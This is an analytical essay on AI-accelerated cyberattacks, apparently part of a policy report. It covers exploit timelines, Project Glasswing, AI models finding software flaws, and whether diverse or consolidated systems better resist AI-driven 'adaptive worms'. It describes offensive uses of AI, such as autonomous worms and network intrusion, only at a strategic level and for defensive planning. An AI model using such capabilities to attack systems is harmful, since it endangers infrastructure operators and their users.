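Attackers are exploiting flaws faster, which makes slow patching riskier. IAPS puts the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation at 20 hours in April 2026, though that average leaves out recent flaws that attackers will exploit later. A company that patches every three months would be too slow even if the true figure were several weeks.

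### Defenders with the same models

Defenders have used AI to find flaws on a scale nobody managed by hand. In 2024, Google's researchers reported the first previously unknown flaw found by an AI model, and through most of 2025 such reports came in ones or tens. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 flaws in open-source software. By April, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

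Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic committed $100 million in credits for its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

IAPS sees two gaps in Glasswing. The volunteers who maintain open-source components may receive little of the programme's money, although millions of products depend on their work. It also appears to leave out Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, whose equipment controls much of the world's industry. IAPS recommends a separate version of the programme for industrial systems and public money for finding and fixing flaws in open-source code.

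Early access helps defenders only if they can make repairs before attackers catch up. IAPS estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones and expected them to match Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner. Seven months is plenty of time to fix a browser and get the update to nearly everyone. In the same period, a factory that patches every quarter might complete two rounds of patches, and one that waits for an annual shutdown might complete none.

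Finding flaws is also easier than fixing them. AI can already do much of the searching. Guan and colleagues cite ARTEMIS, a system of AI agents that beat nine of ten professional testers at finding ways into a live company network. But someone still has to write each patch, check that it breaks nothing and persuade owners to install it. Guan and colleagues want AI to help with the checking, and suggest adapting their own worm to find and patch an organisation's weaknesses.

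Operators of critical services can rehearse attacks in the same way. According to Anthropic, staff at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American research centre, used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, and finished in far less time than a human expert would have needed. Someone still has to fix the weaknesses a rehearsal finds, and a small water company may not have an engineer to do it.

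### Whom AI favours

IAPS fears that attackers will gain most, because they have stronger incentives to automate and fewer obstacles. A criminal who launches a thousand attacks can tolerate 900 failures, but a hospital cannot risk one bad patch on the machines that keep patients alive. A network's defender also has to fix every weakness that matters, while a worm needs only one per host.

The opposite argument is that the software's maker has the source code and can use AI to search it for flaws before release. One fix at that stage can protect millions of machines, and attackers never get the chance to exploit the flaw. Xiao and colleagues argue that removing flaws at the source will last longer than racing to patch them. They recommend rewriting critical components in memory-safe languages such as Rust, which prevent most of the mistakes that let a message overflow into neighbouring memory.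 They also favour protections in processors and compilers that block whole classes of exploit.

The disagreement is largely about whether software improves faster than AI finds the remaining flaws, and how quickly the improvements reach actual machines. Present evidence suggests that defenders of well-funded products that update themselves have a good chance of getting ahead. But a worm's author can choose to attack neglected devices, whose owners probably don't have that chance, because AI makes the flaws easier to exploit while patches still fail to arrive.

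### The case for fewer, better systems

If an adaptive worm depends on usable flaws, a society might do best to concentrate on a few systems and maintain them very well. Firefox shows how hard that is. Xiao and colleagues chose it as close to the best case for defenders, since it updates itself and has a capable team. Yet the fixes they studied had been visible in its public source code for a median of 19 days before users received them, and Mythos Preview built its first exploit within an hour. Mozilla, the browser's maker, has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly updates, which few small projects could do.

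Consolidation also means fewer programs on each host. Guan and colleagues recommend reducing the number of components each machine depends on, which leaves an adaptive worm fewer components to attack. A firm can do this without adopting the same operating system as everyone else.

Memory-safe code would not remove flaws such as factory-set passwords or features like the one Log4Shell exploited. Identical systems could still share one serious mistake, however well built they were otherwise. Once one copy of an adaptive worm found that mistake, the other copies could reuse the attack and spread at closer to the speed of a conventional worm.

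### When each policy wins

Diversity does not change the average loss if all systems are equally secure. But money spent on variety could have gone into security, so the fair comparison is between one good system and several weaker ones. In the invented examples below, each system either falls completely or survives, independently of the others. In the last column, harm is assumed to grow with the square of the share of hosts lost.

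| | Average share lost | Chance of losing everything | Expected harm, as a share of the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system with a 5% chance of falling | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Five systems with a 15% chance each | 15% | 0.008% | 4.8% |
| One system with a 30% chance of falling | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Five systems with a 90% chance each | 90% | 59% | 83% |

In the first pair, the single system loses a third as many hosts on average, but the mixture almost never loses them all. If harm is proportional to the number of hosts lost, the single system is much better. If harm grows with the square of that number, the two are about equal, and if it grows any faster, the mixture is better. If the single system has a 5% chance of falling, each of the five systems in the mixture could have a chance as high as 55% before the mixture became more likely to lose every host.

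In the second pair, a capable adaptive worm might get into nearly every weak system, so running five of them gives little protection, and one better system does better on every measure. Diversity helps only when a worm will often fail to enter the systems, so adding a fifth neglected operating system to four others mostly gives the worm another way in.

It also becomes harder to defend the assumption that the five systems fall independently, because an adaptive worm attacks them all with the same model. If something makes that model unusually good, such as leaked attack notes or a password that works everywhere, all five may fall in the same week.

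### What diversity can still buy

When an exploit costs around $2,000, a handful of different systems adds little to an attacker's expenses, but it does slow an adaptive worm. Suppose the worm needs a day to work out an attack on an unfamiliar platform and a minute to repeat it. In an office of 1,000 identical hosts, nearly all are infected soon after the first day. If the office has ten platforms and the worm has only enough computing power to investigate one at a time, it needs ten days, and a response by the end of day three saves seven-tenths of the machines. If it has enough GPUs to study the other nine platforms at once, it finishes on the second day, so the variety delays it by only a day. Diversity therefore helps most when GPUs are scarce, and less as models become small enough to run anywhere.

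A second system is probably best used for the small part of a network that everything else depends on for recovery. Suppose a firm keeps 95% of its hosts on a system with a 5% chance of falling to a worm, and puts its backups and emergency services on a separate one with a 15% chance. Compared with running everything on the first system, its average loss rises only from 5% to 5.5% of hosts. But its chance of losing both the main system and the means to rebuild it drops from 5% to 0.75%, if the two fail independently. Running half of the firm on the second system would give the same protection against losing both, but would raise the average loss to 10%.

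A backup server with another operating system is not independent if the same administrator's password opens it, or if the worm can reach it from an infected laptop. It needs its own accounts and its own network zone, and at least one copy of the data should be offline. Maersk's server in Ghana survived NotPetya because it was offline, even though it ran the same kind of software as the servers that were destroyed. Being offline would have protected it from an adaptive worm too.
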